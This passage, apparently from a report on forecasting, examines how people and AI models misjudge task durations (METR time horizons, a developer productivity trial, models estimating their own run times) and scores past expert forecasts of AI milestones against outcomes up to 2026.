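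Regression to the mean could also contribute. Kwa and colleagues chose the tasks by their estimated length, so the shortest band probably included some that only looked short. Six tasks are too few to separate this effect from unfamiliarity or from a real error of judgement.

Underestimating how long short tasks take can make AI progress look faster than it is. Weak models succeed only at short tasks, so these errors lower their horizons more than those of stronger models. Based on the SWE-bench time bands, the horizon of Claude 3 Opus was 0.83 minutes, compared with 6.42 on METR's own tasks. For the stronger model o1, it was 51 minutes on SWE-bench and 39 on METR's tasks. The horizon seemed to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the low estimates for easy tasks may be the reason.

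Even METR's own durations can poorly predict how hard short tasks are for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that reading instructions lengthens a task for people without making it much harder for a model.

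### How much time developers thought AI saved

METR has also tested whether programmers can judge their own working time when they use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, and when AI was allowed they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

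| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 24% less |
| Forecasts by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. By these averages, a developer would expect to finish it in 76 minutes with AI, actually take 119, and later believe it had taken about 80.

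The published averages show that the developers underestimated their tasks only when they used AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and those done with AI took 34% longer than those done without it. (The 19% in the table is lower because it allows for the AI tasks having been slightly harder.) These figures imply averages of about 101 minutes without AI and 135 with it. The developers had forecast 106 minutes without AI and 87 with it, so their forecasts were about right for unaided work and about 36% too low for work with AI. The latter is a log error of −0.19, close to the thesis students' −0.21.

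The developers' forecasts for working without AI may look better than they were, because the developers dropped 11 tasks that turned out to be too hard, and those would probably have overrun badly. Still, most of the error seems to come from expecting too much of AI, since the developers knew roughly how long the tasks would take without it. They could also tell which tasks suited AI best. On tasks where they forecast savings of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down, although it didn't save as much time as they expected.

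The developers' belief afterwards that AI had saved them time is harder to explain by bad memory for durations. They recorded how long they spent on each task, and screen recordings gave almost the same result for the effect of AI. But nobody did the same task twice, so even a developer who remembered every duration correctly had to guess how long the AI tasks would have taken without it, and the memory-bias account doesn't cover errors in that guess. Some developers also found the work less tiring with AI, and may have mistaken less effort for less time.

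The outside experts did worse than the developers, even though Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy and described the study to them in detail. This fits the earlier finding that observers are at least as optimistic about working time as the people doing the work, but the experts were forecasting the effect of a tool rather than the length of a task.

### What has changed since 2025

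The slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers who returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. The intervals (95%, if METR used the same convention as before) run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

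The true saving may be much larger, because the experiment lost some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that developers had become so reliant on AI that they wouldn't accept the control condition, which required working without it. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (Birchtree, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

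Developers' own reports can't replace measurements. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The survey respondents weren't the same people as those in the trial, and may have had work that suited AI better, so they could still be right. But METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported. One is that its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined.

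### Models estimating how long people take

Measuring human times is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate how long people need for a task by looking at which models can solve it. They give each task the difficulty score that best explains the models' successes and failures. Comparing these scores with METR's human times, they find that each extra point of difficulty goes with 2.26 times as much human time. They can then estimate the human time for a new task from the models' results alone.

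For comparison, Liu and colleagues asked two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to read task descriptions and estimate how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely distinguished between the longer time bands. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, the models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they would take.

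The narrow range looks like central tendency, the pull of estimates towards the middle, but it may not reflect a flaw in the models. The SWE-bench bands are themselves human estimates, and METR's timings suggest the shortest band is far too short for anyone new to the code. The prompts also included example durations, which may have influenced the answers. And some narrowing is sensible when evidence is incomplete, as it was for the mechanic's repairs.

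The Cybench result has a simpler explanation. Its human times are first-solve times, meaning the time until someone in a competition first solved the challenge. The first solver is usually faster than a typical expert, so an accurate estimate for a typical expert would look too long.

BRIDGE did much better on Cybench, with 92.3% of its estimates between half and double the recorded time. But because Liu and colleagues calibrated it on METR's durations, it will reproduce any errors in them. For example, if METR's times for long tasks are too short, BRIDGE will tend to underestimate other long tasks.

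### Models timing themselves

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models how long they would take to do each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program, summarising an article or composing a haiku. The models gave their estimates in seconds and then did the tasks. The table gives the estimated time divided by the actual time.

| Model | Median ratio | Log of the median | Mean ratio |
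|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | +0.79 | 7.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | +0.56 | 4.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | −0.11 | 2.66 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.26 | 1.48 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the two larger commercial models, overestimated by any measure. The two small open models underestimated by the median but overestimated by the mean, because a few very long guesses raised the mean. Garikaparthi describes Qwen3-8B as overestimating, but its typical estimate was about a fifth too short.

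OLMo3-7B overestimated trivial and easy tasks and underestimated harder ones, a pattern also seen in people in the laboratory. Its estimates were 1.15 times the actual time on trivial tasks, 1.79 times on easy ones, 0.87 times on medium ones, 0.69 times on hard ones and 0.39 times on very hard ones. However, its estimates had no correlation with the actual times (−0.06). A model that answered "20 seconds" to every question would give four times the actual time for a 5-second task and a third of the actual time for a 60-second task. The pattern could therefore have arisen because OLMo3-7B couldn't distinguish short tasks from long ones.

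GPT-5 did have some idea which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.55. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, all the models were nearly perfect at choosing the slower one. But when he selected 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was the quicker one, GPT-5 chose correctly only twice. This suggests that it judged by how hard a task looked, which usually works. Because these pairs were chosen to make that method fail, the low score doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would be wrong in practice.

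The models' estimates were no better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. When it worked in several steps with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes. A person who misremembers how long a task took did experience it, but these models had no clock or other record of the time that had passed.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from text how long tasks take people, but their prompts contain no information about how fast they are running. The same 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a powerful processor and 20 on an ordinary one. Two minutes could be a reasonable estimate for a programmer writing a short program but far too long for GPT-5. GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes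 the improvement to the work taking longer, and so coming closer to the time a person would need, rather than to any better estimate of the model's speed.

Qwen3-8B's results fit this explanation less well. When it reasoned before answering, it produced three to five times as much text, and Garikaparthi concludes that its estimates did not account for the extra work. But if the estimates had stayed the same, the median ratio should have fallen from 0.78 to between about 0.16 and 0.26. It fell only to 0.59, so the estimates probably rose too, but by less than the amount of text did.

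These errors therefore needn't have the same causes as human ones, even where the figures are similar. A person may overestimate a three-minute job by rounding or padding, while GPT-5 can overestimate a four-second job by giving the time a human would take. Models may also have learned some human errors from what people write about how long tasks take. That would most directly affect their estimates of human work, and Liu and colleagues' comparison wasn't designed to detect it.

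Garikaparthi tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, and its successors may make smaller or different errors. An AI system that can check a clock also doesn't need to guess how long it has been working. Garikaparthi recommends that anyone scheduling such systems record how long each type of task takes and use those records to estimate future tasks, which amounts to taking an outside view.

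## Which AI milestones came earlier than forecast, and which later?

Someone who forecasts when AI will write good essays is also estimating how long it will be until a developer first builds a system that can. The forecast is too late if it overestimates that time and too early if it underestimates it. The log proportional error works the same way here as for office tasks. If researchers expect a milestone in ten years and it takes five, the error is +0.30.

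When nobody has reached a milestone, its actual duration is unknown, so we can only put a limit on the forecast's error. For example, if researchers forecast five years and eight have passed, the error is already −0.20, and it becomes more negative each year until someone reaches the milestone.

### The surveys and the tournament

Many of the dated forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey in May and June 2016. About 21% responded, or 352 people. The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and winning at poker, and at least 24 people considered each one.

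The researchers asked when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration can therefore come a year or more after a milestone becomes feasible.

Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues collected these either by naming a probability and asking for the year, or by naming a year and asking for the probability. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second tends to produce later dates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median date is when the average curve reaches 50%.

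Forecasts can differ greatly depending on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Those asked to name a year expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while those asked to name a probability expected it in 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks pushed the date back further. Grace, Stewart and colleagues combined both kinds of answer because nobody knows which is more accurate. Because the gap is so wide, small errors in these median dates mean little.

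Long-range forecasts also change a lot between surveys. In 2019, another team questioned people from the 2016 survey again, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034. It gives the 2016 forecast as 2059, although the 2016 paper itself gives 2049. The predicted date therefore became at least 15 years earlier in three years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues compared people who answered the 2023 survey with people who didn't and found no sign of a strong bias of this kind.

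*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel the institute has since set up, in which 339 experts answer new questions every month.

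### What was forecast and what happened

The table lists forecasts from these sources that were too early or too late, along with some that people might expect to see but that nobody can score yet. Dates are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 survey: 2019 | Probably not reached by 2019 | Probably too early |
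| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 survey: early 2022 | Not reached by October 2023 | Too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2016 survey: mid-2022 | Disputed | Unclear |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2016 survey: early 2026 | Reached by about 2023 | Too late |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 survey: 2027 | Date not yet reached | Open |
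| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2016 survey: early 2034 | Date not yet reached | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 survey: 2050 | Almost certainly feasible | Too late |
| Reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 tournament: 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | July 2025 | Too late |
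| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem without human help | 2023 survey: 2050 | October 2026, on one reading | Too late |
| Score 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Expert panel: end of 2030 | Soon after the panel answered | Too late |
| Solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Expert panel: 23% by 2030 | Hardest tier nearly solved in September 2026 | Probably too late |

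The survey has no forecast for when AI would first beat a top Go player, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, in March 2016, two months before the survey opened. Grace and colleagues instead asked about a harder milestone, beating the best players after no more practice than those players have had. They noted that AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself and Lee perhaps 50,000, a ratio of 2,000 to one. The forecast date for this milestone is still more than seven years away.

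Driverless vehicles are also an unsettled case in the survey. Its question was about truck driving as an occupation, and the median date was 2027. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of the 2023 paper, report that participants in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than those in 2016. For cars, Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets but had paused its rides on freeways. That is well short of general use, but judging how wrong anyone was would require a car company's promise with a specific date.

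Folding laundry did take longer than forecast. The median forecast was 5.6 years, which ran out in early 2022. In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues still gave laundry folding as an example of a task that would require substantial progress in robotics. More than seven years had passed since the forecast, so the log error was −0.12 or worse, regardless of any progress since then.

The evidence on Angry Birds is weaker. The computer game, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, had the shortest forecast in the 2016 survey, at three years. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had progressed more slowly in games than the surveyed researchers expected. Participants in the 2023 survey also gave a future date for Angry Birds, but they had to say how many years remained, which encourages a future date even for something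 AI can already do.

Whether the StarCraft milestone has been met can depend on a few words in the question. In the 2023 version, the program gets only a video of the screen, which would rule out a program that reads the positions of the pieces directly from the game. Levermore changed his mind about this milestone within days of publishing his scores, according to Rethink Priorities, the research organisation he worked for.

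AI could write essays earlier than researchers had forecast. Their median forecast was 9.6 years for an essay that would earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. Chatbots could write such essays by about 2023, after seven years, and Levermore judged that text generation in general had advanced faster than forecast. The log error for essays is about +0.14, which is smaller than the effect that question wording can have.

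### Mathematics

The largest errors are in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude.

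Alpöge guided Claude part of the way, so his proof doesn't quite meet the survey's wording. A result from the month before fits better. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. If this counts as a long-standing problem in mathematics, the milestone took three years instead of the forecast 27, a log error of +0.95.

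The expert panel's question was easier to satisfy, because AI only had to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. According to the news site Aigazine, the panel put the chance of this at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, so its median date was in the 2030s. The Riemann proof meets that description, so this forecast was too late as well.

FrontierMath has no median date to compare, but AI models soon solved most of its hardest problems. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Problems in the undergraduate Putnam competition are much easier, so it is safe to assume that a laboratory could now match the competition's best entrants, about 24 years before the median date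 in the 2016 survey.

A related milestone is harder to judge. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take 43.4 years to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals. AI would also have to come up with the theorems, so proving famous conjectures that mathematicians had already chosen doesn't show that it has reached the milestone. Participants in 2023 reduced the forecast to 22 years, but they still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it either produced the publishable theorems or solved a long-standing problem. AI solved such a problem in 2026, so that gap can't have been right, regardless of when AI writes a bestselling novel.

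### Why early arrivals are easier to find

A milestone forecast for 2050 can't be late before 2050, so in 2026 it has either come early or is still open. This makes these cases weaker evidence than they seem that AI researchers are far too cautious, at least about mathematics.

Suppose that in 2016 a group of researchers forecast 20 milestones for 2035, and that their forecasts are unbiased, so ten will arrive before 2035 and ten after. By the end of 2026, four have arrived. A journalist who collects every forecast with a known outcome finds these four, all at least eight years early, and concludes that the group allowed far too much time. She can't include the other 16, six of which will arrive between 2027 and 2035 and ten later, because they don't have outcomes yet.

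A list of famous missed deadlines is biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out milestones that arrived earlier than forecast.

By December 2026, ten and a half years after the 2016 survey, the median forecast dates for 21 of its 32 milestones have passed, so those 21 can count as either early or late. The other 11, which include the Putnam competition, mathematical research, the bestselling novel and Go, can so far count only as early. The 2023 survey has the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Its participants gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment website from scratch by 2028. If a model can already do this, the milestone came early, but a milestone with the same forecast date that AI hasn't reached can't count as late for another two years.

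A fair test starts by choosing the forecasts without looking at the outcomes. One way is to take every milestone whose median forecast date has passed and count how many arrived by then. If the dates were unbiased, about half should have, or 10 or 11 of the 21 in the 2016 survey. Twelve of these milestones concern language, speech, images or simple programming, six concern games, two concern robots and one concerns sorting numbers, so the result will depend heavily on how AI has done with language.

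This test can't say anything about long forecasts, since none of them has come due. A second version includes them by using probabilities instead of median dates:

expected number reached = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here each p is the probability forecasters gave that a milestone would arrive by today. If the researchers in the example gave each of their 20 milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, they expected four to arrive by then. Four did, so the arrivals the journalist cites as evidence that the researchers were too cautious match the number they expected.

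Newer forecasts are an unreliable substitute for waiting to see whether older ones were right. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with the later rounds and found that the dates for 15 had moved later, which could suggest that the original dates were too early. But some of those dates had already passed by 2023, and respondents asked how many years remain can only give a later one. If the 18 tasks are the ones in the 2016 paper's main chart, this applies to four of them, including laundry and Angry Birds. The result also depends on which years are compared, since the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

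### How the forecasts scored

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore applied the second version of the test to all 32 milestones. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, he used the researchers' probabilities that each milestone would be feasible within five and a half years. He estimated that these added up to about nine milestones. He judged that AI had reached ten, but thought the true number could be anywhere from seven to 15.

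So the researchers as a group were neither too early nor too late. But they could have got the total right while being wrong about most of the individual milestones, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a milestone was reached and 0 if it wasn't. A forecaster who gave a milestone an 80% chance would score 0.04 if AI reached it and 0.64 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, which Levermore corrected to 0.21 after changing his mind about StarCraft and one other milestone.

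He tested whether the forecasts had a general bias by multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5, and then by dividing them by 1.5. Both changes worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27. Any bias shared by all the milestones was therefore probably smaller than a factor of 1.5, which is 0.18 on the log scale.

But a score of 0.21 isn't impressive. Someone who knew that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ones, could have scored the same by giving each a probability of 31%. No one knew the total in advance, so the researchers deserve some credit for getting it about right. Levermore also rounded their probabilities down, which he thinks made the researchers look slightly worse. He found that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave a worse score of 0.31, and concluded that the researchers had some sense of which areas would progress fastest. In his judgement, they still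 underestimated progress in text generation and programming, and overestimated it in games and robotics. These errors offset each other in the total.

The results of the 2022 tournament are less balanced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Participants had given low probabilities to what happened on four measures of AI progress: mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU), reading long texts (QuALITY) and the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows those probabilities.

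| Measure | Experts' probability for the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because a better language model tends to do better on all these tests. If they were independent, the experts' figures would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 500. The Olympiad question also has the selection problem, since forecasters had to name a year and their answers can be scored now only because the event came early. The tournament's forecasts for advanced AI in general are still open. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives them as 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, so for the next two decades events can also show only that these forecasts were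 too late.

The test scores are better evidence, because a model's best score on a given date is known whether it is high or low. Participants also weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

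Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. The institute points out that this was partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which suit such a rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule.

Forecasts for a single year have been closer. At the start of 2025, the project AI Digest invited people to predict the year's best scores on five tests, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, predicting 88% when the best score was 80.9%, and too cautious about the computer security challenges in Cybench,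 predicting 62% when the best score was 82%. Every question had an answer at the end of the year, so none was left out for being unresolved. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the forecasts as about right on the tests, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI.

Even a short-range forecast can be badly wrong. The expert panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2026 was less than half the score already achieved, although later scores could be lower because the test's organisers keep changing the problems.

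### Type of milestone and length of forecast

Even leaving out the milestones that were forecast for distant dates and arrived early, forecasts about text, programming and mathematics have more often been too late than too early, while those about robots have been too early. Levermore found this split among milestones that he chose without regard to outcome, and the tournament's test scores fit the pattern for text, programming and mathematics. The evidence about robots is weaker, because the 2016 survey had only three robot milestones, and the forecast date for one of them, a five-kilometre race against the fastest human runners, hasn't passed. Games don't clearly belong to either group, given the doubts about Angry Birds and StarCraft.

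Tests of AI models may exaggerate how early the other milestones came. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now need only months to master tests meant to stay difficult for years. But developers can tailor models to a test once it exists, and a high score doesn't show that a model can do the work the test represents. The forecasts for essays and mathematical proofs don't have this weakness, because they describe the work itself.

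It is much less clear whether long forecasts err differently from short ones. In the record so far, one-year forecasts missed in both directions, three-year forecasts of test scores were too late, and the forecasts that were wrong by decades were all too late. But decades-long forecasts made since 2016 can't yet have proved too early, because their dates haven't arrived. Regression to the mean would also tend to make long forecasts look too late and short ones too early when milestones are sorted by forecast date, even if length made no difference.

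The type of milestone and the length of the forecast are also hard to separate, because researchers gave different types of milestone very different dates. In 2016 their two longest forecasts were for mathematical research and the Putnam competition, and two of their three shortest were for Angry Birds and laundry. If they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated it in robotics, that alone would make long forecasts look too late and short ones too early.

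Mathematics allows a rough comparison within one type of milestone. Forecasters looking one year ahead were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025. In 2022, forecasters gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold within three years, and others who named a date for AI to solve a long-standing problem were 24 years too late. This pattern is consistent with errors growing with the length of the forecast. However, the one-year forecasters also knew how well models were doing at the start of 2025, while the others made their forecasts before most of that progress.

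## Can findings about task duration explain the errors in AI forecasts?

Findings about how people predict their own tasks may apply to AI forecasts, but several differences between a task and a research milestone can change the direction of the error. For example, a student who predicts when she will finish her thesis is the only person writing it and can plan the remaining work, while a researcher who predicts when AI will fold laundry usually isn't working on the problem and doesn't know which team will solve it.

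When people predict their own finishing dates, the things they overlook, such as illness and other people's requests, can only cause delay. In research, something a forecaster overlooks can also make a milestone arrive sooner. Suppose she correctly estimates that a milestone needs 100 team-years of work, sees five teams working on it, and predicts that they will take 20 years. If the number of teams doubles every two years, they will finish in less than seven years, about 13 years earlier than she predicted.

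A milestone also counts as reached when the first team reaches it. If each of ten teams independently has a 10% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A forecaster who pictures one typical team will therefore predict a date that is too late.

A milestone also has no clear starting date, so forecasts usually count only the years remaining. If a problem takes 40 years to solve, and someone predicts after 38 years that it needs four more, her log proportional error is +0.30. This is the same error as someone who allows 20 minutes for a ten-minute job, although she misjudged the length of the whole effort by only 5%.

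Finally, people who predict how long an everyday task will take soon find out whether they were right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that AI forecasters rarely get such quick feedback, and that experts in any field judge poorly without it.

### Applying the planning fallacy to AI

Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, considered whether the planning fallacy affects them. The economist Robin Hanson had asked about 15 AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5% or 10%. At a constant pace, the time remaining is:

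remaining years = (20 ÷ fraction covered) − 20

An answer of 5% implies another 380 years, and 10% implies 180. Yet experts who were asked directly for a date expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that the direct question may invite the inside view and Hanson's question the outside view. If so, the direct answers would be too early for the same reason that the students' thesis dates were. Grace also lists other explanations, including Hanson's small sample, his possible influence on the people he talked to, and the chance that researchers had good reason to expect faster progress.

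A larger sample gave the planning fallacy less support. The 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts included a version of Hanson's question, which takes an outside view. According to the group's *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), the answers imply a median date of 2056, the same as when researchers simply named a year.

Hanson, however, had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. The answers of the eight such people in the 2016 survey imply a wait of 142 years from 2020, compared with 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience. Newcomers may exaggerate the importance of recent advances. But if progress has sped up, the veterans' average pace is out of date because it includes the slow early years. If a field covered 5% of the distance in 20 years and its pace doubles every ten, it will cover the rest in about 39 years, whereas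 extrapolating from its average pace would give 380.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, criticized Hanson's method in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). One of Hanson's experts had estimated 20 years of progress in analogical reasoning at 5%. Christiano gave a language model ten letter puzzles of a kind used in that field, and it solved nine. Letter puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, but the result is hard to reconcile with a pace of 5% every 20 years.

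Armstrong and colleagues apply the research differently, by distinguishing milestones that need "grind" (a predictable amount of hard work) from those that need new insights. They say that managers can often predict grind well if they aren't directly involved in the project, and cite the 1994 paper by Buehler and colleagues. That paper doesn't support the claim, because its observers were no more accurate than the students. The distinction is still useful. Armstrong and colleagues expect much larger errors for milestones that need insight, and give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved.

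Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether people should adjust their AI forecasts to correct for patterns in earlier ones, such as repeated over-hype. If AI researchers were prone to a general planning fallacy, moving all their forecast dates later should make the forecasts more accurate. Levermore multiplied the forecast times from the 2016 survey by 1.5, and the forecasts became less accurate. This counts against a general planning fallacy over the first six years or so, although Levermore cautions that accuracy on near milestones may not carry over to distant ones.

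### A rival explanation from computing

Forecasters can also predict too late a date because they reasoned well from a wrong figure. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an analysis of two detailed AI forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Tom Davidson. Both forecasts had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

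If a milestone needs R times as much effective compute as is available today, and the amount multiplies by g every year, then:

years needed = log R ÷ log g

As an invented example, suppose forecasters expect effective compute to grow fourfold each year, but it actually grows tenfold. They will predict that a milestone needing 1,000 times today's effective compute is five years away instead of three, and that one needing a million times is ten years away instead of six. The log proportional error is +0.22 in both cases. A steady underestimate of growth therefore makes forecasts too late by the same factor for every milestone that depends on computing, whether it is near or distant, novel or familiar. The psychological findings predict errors that differ between milestones, so we can tell the explanations apart.

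AI researchers knew that computing mattered. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of five over the previous decade instead of 20. The median answer was that AI would have made 50% less progress, compared with 30% less if there had been half as many researchers. But forecasters can know that computing matters without knowing how fast it will grow.

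### Near and distant milestones

If central tendency affects AI forecasts, we would expect people to date the nearest milestones too late and the most distant ones too early. Surveys seem to show the opposite, but this evidence is inconclusive. Regression to the mean affects it, and the dates predicted for the most distant milestones haven't passed yet, so we can't tell whether they were too early.

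The evidence is better that forecasters favour certain lengths of time. In the 2016 survey, half the researchers estimated when each milestone would have an even chance of being feasible. For 15 of the 32 milestones, their median answer was exactly ten years. These included transcribing speech in a noisy room, winning a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot, and working out the laws of physics in a virtual world. The other researchers gave probabilities instead, and their median chances of success within ten years for these three milestones differed widely, at 65%, 30% and 20% respectively.

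Ten years seems to be a convenient answer here, like five minutes in the office experiments, and it hides differences people can see when the question is asked another way. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar habit in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made.

A proper test of central tendency requires milestones with difficulty set in advance, like the stacks of paper of different heights. METR's time horizons come close to meeting this requirement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median forecasts of an expert panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel forecast horizons at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% rate in METR's main results.

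| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months. To go from there to eight hours in 2030, it would need to double only about once every three years. Experts therefore expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or were more cautious about the later milestone for some other reason. (The two medians may come from different people, so the slowdown in a typical expert's own forecasts could be smaller.)

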